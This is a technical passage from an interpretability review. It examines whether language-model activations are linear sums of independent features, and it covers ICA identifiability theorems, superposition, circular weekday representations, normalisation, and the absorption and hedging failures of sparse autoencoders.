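The proof is short. With $m \ge d$ we can factor $V$ into a readout and a linear encoder, so perfect prediction is possible, and every optimal network must achieve it. Equal probabilities have equal log ratios, so for any two labels $y$ and $y'$,

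$$(r_y - r_{y'})^\top h(s) = (v_y - v_{y'})^\top s,$$

where $r_y$ and $v_y$ are rows of $R$ and $V$. The right-hand side is linear in $s$. Together, these equations determine everything in $h$ that affects the predictions, so that part of $h$ must be linear as well.

This does not make the whole layer exactly linear. The leftover $\nu(s)$ can be any non-linear function, and it would affect an ICA algorithm applied to the activations even though it doesn't affect the readout. The theorem also covers only the layer just before the readout, and it gets linearity by assuming that the log ratios of the labels are linear in $s$. If they were linear in the cubes $s_i^3$ instead, the same proof would make $h$ linear in the cubes.

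If $m < d$, the optimal $h$ is generically non-linear. Suppose a linear encoder $As$ were optimal. Some non-zero latent vectors satisfy $As = 0$, and on those the network gives every label the same probability, although the true probabilities vary. A flexible encoder could adjust $h$ separately around each of these points, so the linear encoder is optimal only if no small adjustment helps at any of them. Zhou and Klindt show that this forces all the rows of $R$ to be equal. The network would then give all labels equal probability on every input, and another linear encoder would do better, contradicting the assumption that $As$ is optimal.

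One experiment tested the change at $m = d$ by comparing a linear encoder with a non-linear one, a small network with three hidden layers of 128 units. It used eight latent variables, all relevant to 64 labels ($n = d = 8$), and layers with $m$ = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. The latent variables were exponential, Gaussian or spread over a sphere, and each configuration was run with ten random seeds. When $m$ was below eight, the non-linear encoder always predicted the labels better, but its advantage shrank as $m$ approached eight. With eight or ten dimensions, both encoders predicted the labels almost perfectly.

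None of these latent variables was sparse, meaning exactly zero on most inputs. The theorem also excludes sparse variables, because it assumes a continuous density. Its proof, however, needs only a continuous density in some region that contains an $s$ with $As = 0$. Independent toy features can meet this condition on inputs where all of them are active at once, but with $n = 8$ and $p = 0.05$ the probability of such an input is about 4 in 100 billion. So the optimum may be non-linear for sparse features too, but the proof gives no reason to expect a noticeable departure from linearity.

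A further theorem covers sparse latent variables. Suppose that at most $k$ of the $n$ variables are non-zero at once, and that the labels depend on them only through a projection $A_0s$ with $d$ entries, where $d$ can be much smaller than $n$. Suppose also that any $2k$ columns of $A_0$ are linearly independent. If $m \ge d$, the part of $h$ that the readout uses is again $As$, and $A$ maps the same vectors to zero as $A_0$ does. Two different $k$-sparse vectors can't produce the same $As$, because their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so neither $A_0$ nor $A$ maps it to zero. Anyone who knows $A$ can therefore recover all $n$ variables from $As$ by finding the sparsest solution.

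Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 latent variables in eight dimensions. Sparse inference with a known mixing matrix recovered the variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active. The best linear decoder explained only about half of their variance, roughly the ratio of dimensions to variables, $8/16$. Dictionary learning also had to find the matrix. Its estimates had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active, and were notably worse when more were. The guarantee here comes from sparsity rather than ICA, because features can't be independent if there is a hard limit on how many are active.

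Superposition, with $n > m$, can fall on either side of the threshold:

| Case | Optimal representation | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|
| $d \le n \le m$ | Linear, apart from what the readout ignores | Not needed |
| $d \le m < n$ | Linear, apart from what the readout ignores | Yes, because the labels depend on only $d$ combinations of the features |
| $m < d \le n$ | Generically non-linear | Yes, because the layer has too few dimensions for the task |

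(The paper calls $m < d$ "undercomplete", where this reference speaks of an overcomplete model.)

The linear overcomplete model matches the middle row, but the usual account of superposition, in which a network has more useful features than it has room for, matches the bottom row. The negative theorem doesn't apply to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues because its encoder is linear by construction and its decoder is non-linear, while Zhou and Klindt combine a flexible encoder with a linear readout. A middle layer of a real network has non-linear layers on both sides, so neither model describes it well. Even for a last layer, we don't know which row applies. GPT-2 Small predicts one of about 50,000 tokens from 768 dimensions, so $d$ could be far larger than $m$, but nobody has a way to measure $d$.

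### Circles and curves

The best-known evidence against one direction per feature is that language models can represent the days of the week in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE directions by similarity and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles of the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

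A two-dimensional arrangement might still be just two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore call it irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent, and dog breeds, with a direction for each breed, because no two are active together. Real data never satisfy such definitions perfectly, so the researchers scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups by degree of irreducibility. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

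Engels and colleagues also showed that models use these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to the position of a different day on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about that other day.

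Other concepts form curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that differed only in an age, a temperature or a colour. The points lay along smooth, bent shapes, and colours formed a bowl with hue varying around it. Such a curve violates proportionality because raising the temperature changes the direction of the feature's contribution as well as its length.

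Both papers still write $h$ as a sum. Engels and colleagues replace each term $s_ia_i$ with $V_if_i$, where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and $V_i$ has a column for each. Bhalla and colleagues add points on curved surfaces, though they use this model for analysis and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. ICA can partly adapt to these changes. If the lists $f_i$ are independent of each other, the log characteristic function of $h$ is still a sum, now with one term per subspace. A step perpendicular to a whole subspace removes its term, so the differencing proof still works with planes in place of lines, as long as the planes meet only at the origin. If a rival model then contains a new plane that meets each original plane only at the origin, the new plane's contents must be Gaussian. This could single out a "weekday plane", but not any pair of axes within it.

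The ring of weekdays may also be less circular than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the positions between two days. They moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed and found that the model's later activations and predictions changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Moving an activation in a layer near the output gave a smoother response, like the one earlier work had taken as evidence of continuity.

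If the ring encoded continuous time, "late on Monday" should lie partway to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen such shifts. Gupta and colleagues also found them, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the weekday plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

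Uncertain prompts didn't fill the gaps either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations mostly stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite day. Seven ordinary features would behave this way if each had its own direction and a strength that varied with confidence. But weekdays favour that reading because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

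Their data also include one of the more direct tests of additivity in a language model. They took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. If context and weekday simply add, changing the context should shift all seven points by the same vector. In the weekday plane, activations for the same day were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 ring radii. Subtracting each context's average over its seven versions reduced this to 0.23. The shared shift therefore accounts for roughly seven eighths of the variance in this scatter, since $(0.23/0.65)^2 \approx 0.13$. The rest depends on the combination of day and context, and part of it comes from contexts that enlarge or shrink the whole ring. Additivity is a good approximation here, but clearly not exact.

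### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

SAEs always leave part of the activations unexplained, so Shi and colleagues include a residual of "unmodeled structure or noise" in their notation. If $h = As$ held exactly, we might expect the residual to vanish as dictionaries grow.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates an SAE's error into two parts. One is the best linear prediction of the error from the activation vector, which we would expect to find if the SAE had not yet learned some features. The other is the rest of the error. As the dictionaries grew, this non-linear part stayed about constant in middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, provided that the average number of active latents was fixed. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had a smaller error than general-purpose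 SAEs, but a larger fraction of it was non-linear.

An SAE can make non-linear errors on perfectly linear data, so the non-linear part of its error isn't necessarily the share of the layer that violates $h = As$. Suppose a layer has a single feature, and the SAE outputs zero for values below 0.2 and reconstructs larger ones correctly. The error is $s$ for small values and zero for large ones, which is not a linear function of $h$. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder can't recover sparse features optimally even when the mixing is linear. The non-linear part also fell when the SAE could use more latents at once, so at least some of it comes from the limit on active latents. The rest could come from curved features or from many weak linear ones that the SAE leaves out to stay sparse.

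### Normalisation

For one source of non-linearity we don't need any measurements. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide each activation vector by a measure of its length. If $As$ enters such a layer, a multiple of

$$\frac{As}{\lVert As \rVert}$$

comes out, and the denominator depends on every active feature. A feature of value 1 that is active alone contributes a vector of length 1. If a second feature of value 1 with a perpendicular direction joins it, its contribution drops to 0.71.

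An overcomplete ICA model is impossible after exact normalisation. Suppose every activation vector has length 1 and $h = As$ with independent features, none of them constant. Fix all the features except $s_i$, and let $c$ be the sum of their contributions. As $s_i$ varies, $h$ moves along the line $c + s_ia_i$. A line meets a sphere in at most two points, so $s_i$ can take only two values. Because the features are independent, these values are the same for every $c$. The midpoint between the two points is perpendicular to $a_i$, so $c^\top a_i$ must also be the same for every $c$, which requires $a_i$ to be perpendicular to all the other feature directions. This holds for every feature, so all $n$ directions are mutually perpendicular and $n \le m$.

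Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 before looking for non-Gaussian directions, so a linear model with more than $m$ independent features can only approximate the scaled vectors.

The linear approximation may be a good one, because the length of a sum of many features doesn't vary much. In the earlier example with 7,680 toy features, 768 dimensions and $p = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the length is about 8% of its average, so normalisation would make each feature's contribution vary by about as much. Many transformers also normalise only a copy of the running activation vector before passing it to the next component. The running vector remains a plain sum of everything earlier components have added, so how linear the mixing is depends on where $h$ is measured.

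### Redefining the features

Whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature, so defenders of linearity can answer all this evidence by redefining the features. Elhage and colleagues remark that even their own examples of non-linear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". For example, if a layer contains a term that depends on $s^2$, we can call $s^2$ a feature and the layer is linear again.

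Without further conditions the reply always succeeds, since even the neurons could count as features, and so it says little about the network. ICA also requires the new features to be independent, and the circle shows how this can fail. Let $\theta$ be a uniformly random angle and

$$h = \cos\theta\; a_1 + \sin\theta\; a_2.$$

This is exactly linear in the two features $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Both have mean zero, and they are uncorrelated, since

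$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta\,\sin\theta] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\sin 2\theta] = 0.$$

But they are not independent, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. If the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0. The expected product of their squares is $\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta] = 1/8$, whereas independence would give $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$.

Changing the axes doesn't help either, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The argument about vectors of constant length also rules out adding more features. Independent features can produce at most four points on a circle, from two perpendicular directions with two values each, so they can't produce seven evenly spaced weekdays. Hyvärinen used four evenly spaced points to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent, and turning the axes by 45 degrees makes those coordinates independent.

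Interactions between features lead to the same trade. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A layer that distinguishes the two scenes needs something more, such as a feature for "blue triangle". Language has many cases of this kind, and *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) mentions "hot dog" and "take off", whose meanings are not the sum of their parts. In the simplest version, the layer contains

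$$h = s_1a_1 + s_2a_2 + s_1s_2\,a_3,$$

and we restore linearity by defining $s_3 = s_1s_2$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent on-or-off features with $p = 0.05$, then $s_3$ has a correlation of 0.22 with each of them, and it is active exactly when both are.

How much independence we lose depends on the new features we choose. Suppose each weekday appears on one token in 10,000. If we describe the days by seven on-or-off features, in line with the results of Gupta and colleagues, no two are ever active together. If they were independent, a given pair would coincide on one token in 100 million, so the violation is tiny. If we use $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ instead, both are non-zero on nearly every weekday token, over a thousand times as often as they would be if they were independent.

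That workaround suits a few rare, separate values, but a continuous feature such as temperature or hue does not divide into separate values. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs cover curved features with many latents, each responding to a limited stretch of the curve. Where these stretches overlap, neighbouring latents are active together, and the description is linear only because its features are strongly dependent.

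## Are the features independent?

The uniqueness theorems require exactly independent features. Redefining features to restore linearity often makes them dependent, and ordinary features, such as "written in French" and "mentions Paris", may be dependent even without being redefined.

### What independence would mean for text

On-or-off features are independent if, for every group of them, the probability that all are active on a random token from a corpus equals the product of their separate probabilities. Under independence, if one token in 1,000 mentions Paris, then the same fraction of French tokens must mention Paris, and so must the same fraction of French tokens from cookery books. Text can violate independence in several ways.

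| Dependence | Example | Could another corpus remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared topic | Loop variables and code comments both occur in code | Often, by keeping to one topic |
| Implication | Every dog is an animal | Only if one of the two stops varying |
| Exclusion | A token that names Monday doesn't name Tuesday | Only if one of the two stops varying |
| Persistence | The token after a French token is usually French | Yes, by taking one token per document |

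Dependence caused by a shared topic is the easiest kind to avoid. In the earlier example of code and prose, using only the code would reduce the correlation between the two features from 0.08 to zero. But changing the text can't stop a "dog" feature from implying an "animal" feature, because every dog is an animal.

Persistence relates the features of one token to those of the next. It doesn't affect the theorems, which concern the distribution of $h$ for a single random token. That distribution is the same whether French tokens are scattered or come in long runs. But persistence does make estimates less precise. If a feature switches on and off as a simple Markov chain, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, then a million consecutive tokens give an estimate of its activation probability only as precise as about 53,000 independent tokens would.

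We can measure the other kinds of dependence with correlation or mutual information. Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one feature's value from another's, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Correlation can be small even when one feature implies another. If "animal" is active on 20% of tokens, and "dog" is active on 0.1% and only when "animal" is, their correlation is only 0.06.

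Independent features can also be mistaken for dependent ones. Researchers often call one SAE latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that this test makes very frequent latents the parents of many unrelated ones. A feature active on 99% of tokens is also active on 99% of the tokens where any feature independent of it is active.

### Dependent features in toy models

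Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on two kinds of dependent features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether the features are all zero or all active, but each active feature gets its own value. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The model gave correlated features perpendicular directions when it had enough room. With less room, it placed them close together, so that they interfered positively. With still less, it represented only their sum. In one experiment, three correlated pairs shared two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into a single direction. Anti-correlated features tended to interfere negatively, which favours opposite directions.

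So dependence can break another premise of the uniqueness argument, because a collapsed or exactly opposite pair lies on one line.

Even when the directions remain distinct, standard algorithms can fail to recover dependent features. In a correlated pair with $p = 0.05$, the two feature values have a correlation of 0.74. An algorithm that whitens the data returns uncorrelated components, so it can't return these two features. It could instead return their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated.

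Larger toy models had what Elhage and colleagues call local almost-orthogonal bases. The features in each correlated set had nearly perpendicular directions, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. If real layers behave like this, a researcher could study a narrow topic as though its features didn't overlap. But the features would still be dependent, so this would help ICA less than it would help methods that only need small overlaps.

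### Real word statistics

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced these very simple toy sets with features that have realistic correlations and are still known exactly. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each feature vector $s$ is a list of zeros and ones that shows which of these words occur in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained on about 1.6 million such vectors. The network was the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so $h = As$ holds exactly.

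With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order. The months also form a circle in the word counts, because January occurs with December and February more often than with August.

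The reason related words share directions is visible in the decoder. Before the ReLU, its reading for word $i$ is

$$\lVert a_i\rVert^2 s_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (a_i^\top a_j)\,s_j + b_i.$$

The sum is the interference. If the words are independent, the interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps it small. But if word $j$ usually occurs together with word $i$, a positive overlap $a_i^\top a_j$ raises the reading for word $i$ mostly when word $i$ is present, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". When "December" occurs without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false reading.

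The effect is especially strong for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames. The model barely reconstructs any of these words when no other word is active, but it explains more than half of each word's variance in real passages. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction.

Weight decay encourages this sharing because sharing makes the weights smaller. If each of $n$ words has its own direction of length about 1, the squared lengths add up to about $n$. If the model instead projects the data onto its $m$ main directions of variation, the total is only $m$. With $n = 10{,}000$ words and $m = 200$ dimensions, that is a fiftieth as much.

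Some words depend more than others on the words they occur with. Prieto and colleagues tested how well a purely linear decoder could recover each word from an 800-dimensional model. The decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder to reach that level. Frequent words also separate at smaller layer sizes. The months became nearly perpendicular while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern, which fits the order of preference Elhage and colleagues observed.

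For ICA, these results mean that dependence affects $A$ as well as $s$. The words that most often occur together also tend to have the closest directions, so the most dependent pairs are the hardest to separate, even with a correct model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) likewise found that correlations in the input constrain how features are arranged. A researcher can analyze the network on a new corpus, but $A$ still reflects the dependence in the training corpus.

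### Co-activation in language models

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured how strongly the firing of different SAE latents is correlated, using 20,480 latents from one layer of GPT-2 Large and 35 million tokens. For each pair, Levinson computed the phi coefficient $\varphi$, the ordinary correlation between two on-or-off variables. Over about 209 million pairs, the average absolute value of $\varphi$ was 0.0023.

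This small average is weak evidence of near-independence, because latents this rare could hardly produce a large one. About 64 of the 20,480 latents are active per token, so each is active on about 0.3% of tokens on average. Two latents with that activation probability that never fire together have $\varphi = -0.003$, so an average of 0.0023 is compatible with many pairs of latents never firing together. If we treat the tokens as independent draws, the average is also more than ten times what sampling noise would produce for independent latents, so the dependence is real, though small.

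Many small correlations can also add up. Each latent is paired with 20,479 others. If every correlation were $+0.0023$ and all latents were equally frequent, the number of active latents per token would have nearly 50 times the variance expected under independence. Real correlations have mixed signs, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why a small average pairwise correlation doesn't establish that thousands of features are jointly independent.

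*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups SAE latents that tend to fire on the same documents into "lobes", then tests whether a classifier can predict a latent's lobe from its direction. The classifier did better with the real directions than with random ones, so latents that fire together also tend to point in similar directions, as in the word experiment.

Unlike the word experiment, all these measurements describe SAE latents, which training may have selected partly because they seldom fire together. If so, the features themselves could be strongly dependent even though the latents show low co-activation.

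### A parent and its child

The simplest case has two features. Let $P$ be "animal", active on 20% of inputs, and let $C$ be "dog", active on a quarter of those, or 5% of all inputs. Both have the value 1 when active, and their directions are $a$ and $b$. Only three activation vectors occur: $0$ on 80% of inputs, $a$ on 15% and $a + b$ on 5%.

Now define $Q = P - C$, or "animal but not dog". Then

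$$P\,a + C\,b = Q\,a + C\,(a+b).$$

The two sides are equal on every input, so "animal" and "dog" fit the data exactly as well as "animal but not dog" and "dog". In the second description, the dog feature has direction $a + b$ instead of $b$. The table also includes a third description, which uses $P$ and $Q$.

| Features | Directions | Correlation | Mutual information | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
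| Animal; dog | $a,\ b$ | 0.46 | 0.124 bits | 0.25 |
| Animal but not dog; dog | $a,\ a+b$ | −0.10 | 0.012 bits | 0.20 |
| Animal; animal but not dog | $a+b,\ -b$ | 0.84 | 0.448 bits | 0.35 |

Neither of the first two pairs is independent, but the unintended pair has only a tenth of the mutual information of the intended one. A search for the most independent features would therefore select the unintended pair.

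No other pair of linear coordinates has lower mutual information than $Q$ and $C$. The mutual information of two features is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, where entropy is the uncertainty in bits. All three pairs of $P$, $Q$ and $C$ distinguish the same three cases, so their joint entropy is always 0.884 bits. The separate entropies are 0.722 for $P$, 0.610 for $Q$ and 0.286 for $C$, so $Q$ and $C$ have the lowest sum. Any pair of linear coordinates other than these three includes one that takes three different values, so its mutual information is at least 0.286 bits.

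The same result holds whenever the parent is active on fewer than half of all inputs, as sparse features always are. The parent then has higher entropy than either the child or the parent without the child, so the unintended pair is the most independent.

Practical ICA algorithms don't minimise mutual information exactly, but they give a similar result. Suppose an algorithm whitens these data and then maximises kurtosis. Its first component is the dog feature, which has an excess kurtosis of about 15. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, which makes it $Q + 0.16\,C$. Its value is 1 for a cat but only 0.16 for a dog. The recovered directions are $a$ and $0.84a + b$, so the algorithm has moved 84% of the animal direction into the dog feature.

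The exchange affects only two terms of the sum $As$, so it works with any number of other features and dimensions. It can also change the number of features. The feature "names a day of the week" is active exactly when one of the seven day features is active, so we can add its direction to each of the seven day directions and then remove it, leaving seven features instead of eight.

The theorem doesn't settle these cases, because it applies only to descriptions with independent features, and the three-point data have no such description. Anyone who prefers "animal" and "dog" needs a reason from outside the distribution of $h$, such as how later layers use the direction $a$.

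### Feature absorption

SAEs can also learn a sum of features in place of a single feature when the features are dependent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the frequent one did. The SAE learned one latent that fired for the frequent feature only when the rarer one was absent, and another whose direction was the sum of the two. They call this feature absorption.

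The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. If both features fire on a fraction $p_{11}$ of inputs and the parent fires alone on $p_{10}$, the intended latents have a total activity of $2p_{11} + p_{10}$. Absorption lowers this to $p_{11} + p_{10}$, and reconstruction is still perfect. In the animal example, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If the SAE must keep its directions at length 1, the dog latent has to fire more strongly, and the penalty falls only to 0.22. Sparsity and independence therefore both favour the unintended pair.

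An SAE can absorb part of a parent feature's direction even if the child sometimes fires without the parent. In a case where this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were active, compared with 1 when the parent was active alone.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short". A different latent, for variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead. Its direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Removing this component eliminated nearly all of the latent's effect on the model's spelling. The model therefore seems to use a common "starts with S" direction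 even on "short", where the first latent doesn't fire.

A different trade can eliminate the children instead of the parent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers $k$ children active at once, each with a part of size $\alpha$ that it doesn't share with the others. If an SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ per active latent, separate latents for the children cost $k\lambda$. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

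$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When only one child is active, using the shared latent never lowers the loss. Zhang tested a consequence of this boundary on families of related words in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. On families held out from the analysis, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of $-0.61$ and $-0.91$ in the two layers tested.

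Both pairs fit the data, so the choice between them depends on the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an SAE whose first latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones. In a toy hierarchy, this SAE recovered the true parent and child features, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents.

### Feature hedging

Dependence also affects SAEs with too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the second feature could fire only together with the first, the latent pointed mostly along the first, with a component along the second about a quarter as large.

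That fraction is close to what minimising squared error alone would produce. If we ignore the constant vector, the best single direction is the main axis of the data, which contains 0.24 of the second feature for every unit of the first. In the animal example, a lone "animal" latent would point along $a + 0.30b$, so it would respond more strongly to dogs than to other animals.

Hedging requires only that the features be correlated. When two features tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. When the features were positively correlated, a strong sparsity penalty could prevent hedging.

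Absorption gets worse as SAEs become wider, and hedging gets worse as they become narrower. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and checking how far the existing directions moved along the new ones. They found hedging in every SAE they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more, because their first latents act as a narrow SAE. In a toy hierarchy, giving the first latents a quarter of the usual weight in the loss made the two errors nearly cancel. The researchers also showed that a single weight can't always balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

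### Can near-independence be enough?

A defender of the ICA argument could reply that most pairs of features are nearly independent, and that a few related pairs needn't make a method fail. The toy hedging experiments lend this some support. An SAE with as many latents as features recovered both features in a correlated pair and both in an anti-correlated pair. The stated probabilities imply correlations of about 0.13 and $-0.11$ for these pairs.

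*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its SAE training algorithm recovers all the features if a measure of their co-occurrence stays well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. But this limit tightens as $n$ grows, and a parent feature that is active whenever its child is would push the measure far above it.

The reply works for the overcomplete theorem if the dependence stays within small groups. Suppose "animal" and "dog" depend on each other but are independent of everything else. The differencing proof can then treat them as one plane, as with the weekdays. If no other feature direction lies in that plane, a rival model with the same group must have the same directions for all the other features, however many there are, and only the division within the plane is ambiguous.

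Weak dependence among all the features is harder to deal with. If a topic changes the probabilities of thousands of features, those features form one group whose directions may span the whole layer. If they do, no nonzero step is perpendicular to all of them, and the differencing proof can't start. The proof also relies on terms cancelling exactly, so it doesn't bound how far the directions could move if the features were only almost independent.

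Restricting the corpus to one topic can also help, but someone has to identify the topics first, and each topic may contain smaller ones.

### Weaker conditions than independence

Another reply is to weaken the premise. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which requires that the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of another:

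$$\mathbb{E}(s_i \mid s_j) = \mathbb{E}(s_i)\quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

Two sources can satisfy this and still be dependent. For example, they may always be active together, as long as each, when active, is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the other's value.

Ribot and colleagues prove that $A$ is still identifiable under this condition if it is square and invertible and the sources are sufficiently general. Non-Gaussianity alone isn't enough, because the cosine and sine of a random angle are pairwise mean independent, but so are the coordinates along any other perpendicular axes. The sources are general enough if, after each is scaled to variance 1, at most one has a third cumulant of zero or all their fourth cumulants are different. Ribot and colleagues also show that if mean independence fails for even one ordered pair of sources, cumulants of any single order above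 the second no longer identify a generic $A$.

Requiring only mean independence helps little with features that exclude or imply one another. For on-or-off features, the expected value is the probability of being active, so mean independence of a pair is the same as ordinary independence. More generally, features that are never negative violate mean independence in both cases. If one feature excludes another, the second has an expected value of zero whenever the first is active, but a positive one overall. If a child implies its parent, the child's expected value is likewise zero whenever the parent is inactive. Exclusion is compatible with mean independence only for signed features whose positive and negative values average to zero.

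The theorem also doesn't extend to more features than dimensions, as a small example shows. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be independent signed features with directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, each equal to $-1$, $0$ or $1$, with $-1$ and $1$ equally likely. We can describe the same data with four features, at most one of which is active at a time:

| Case | Direction of the active feature |
|---|---|
| Only $r_1$ is active | $a_1$ |
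| Only $r_2$ is active | $a_2$ |
| Both are active with the same sign | $a_1 + a_2$ |
| Both are active with opposite signs | $a_1 - a_2$ |

Each of the four features is positive as often as it is negative, and is zero whenever another is active. Its expected value is therefore zero whatever the others are, so the four satisfy pairwise mean independence, as do the original two. We therefore can't use this condition to determine whether there are two feature directions or four. Adding the same independent signed features to both descriptions makes both overcomplete without resolving the ambiguity. Requiring full independence resolves it, because the four features are never active together and so can't be independent.

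## Uniqueness from sparsity without independence

Dictionary-learning theorems also prove that feature directions are unique, but they assume a limit on how many features are active at once instead of independence. Each activation vector must combine at most $k$ directions, which makes its list of feature values $k$-sparse. It doesn't matter how often two features occur together, as long as each sometimes occurs without the other.

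### Spark

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If two feature directions lie on the same line, the spark is 2. If no two lie on the same line but three lie in the same plane, the spark is 3. Almost every matrix with $m$ rows and more than $m$ columns has the largest possible spark, $m+1$.

If we know $A$ and its spark is greater than $2k$, two different $k$-sparse lists can't give the same activation vector, as in the sparse theorem of Zhou and Klindt. If the spark is $2k$ or less, some nontrivial combination of at most $2k$ columns is zero. We can split its terms between the two sides of an equation, with at most $k$ on each side, to get two different $k$-sparse lists with the same activation vector.

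With generic directions in 768 dimensions, the feature values are therefore unique for up to 384 active features. The shapes in trained toy models allow far fewer. A single triangle or pentagon lowers the spark of the whole layer to 3, which allows only $k = 1$. An opposite pair lowers it to 2, which rules out even $k = 1$ unless we also require non-negative values.

### Intersecting planes

When $A$ is unknown, the proofs use the subspaces the data occupy. Take five generic directions in four dimensions, with at most $k = 2$ features active at a time. The spark is 5, greater than $2k = 4$, and the activation vectors lie on ten planes, one for each pair of features. Suppose another dictionary $b_1, \dots, b_5$ can also express every activation vector using at most two of its directions.

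1. The rival has ten pairs too. If one of the original planes contains 11 activation vectors, no two of them on the same line, then at least two of the 11 use the same rival pair. Two such vectors determine a plane, so the original plane is also the plane of that rival pair.
2. The ten original planes are all different, because any four of the original directions are linearly independent. If each contains 11 such vectors, they therefore match all ten rival pairs.
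3. The plane of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and the plane of $b_1$ and $b_3$ meet along $b_1$. Both are original planes, and two original planes meet in a line only if they share a feature. So $b_1$ lies along that feature's direction, and the same argument applies to $b_2, \dots, b_5$.

This argument doesn't use probabilities. It requires that every pair occur and that the two values in each pair vary relative to each other, but one pair may be a million times more common than another.

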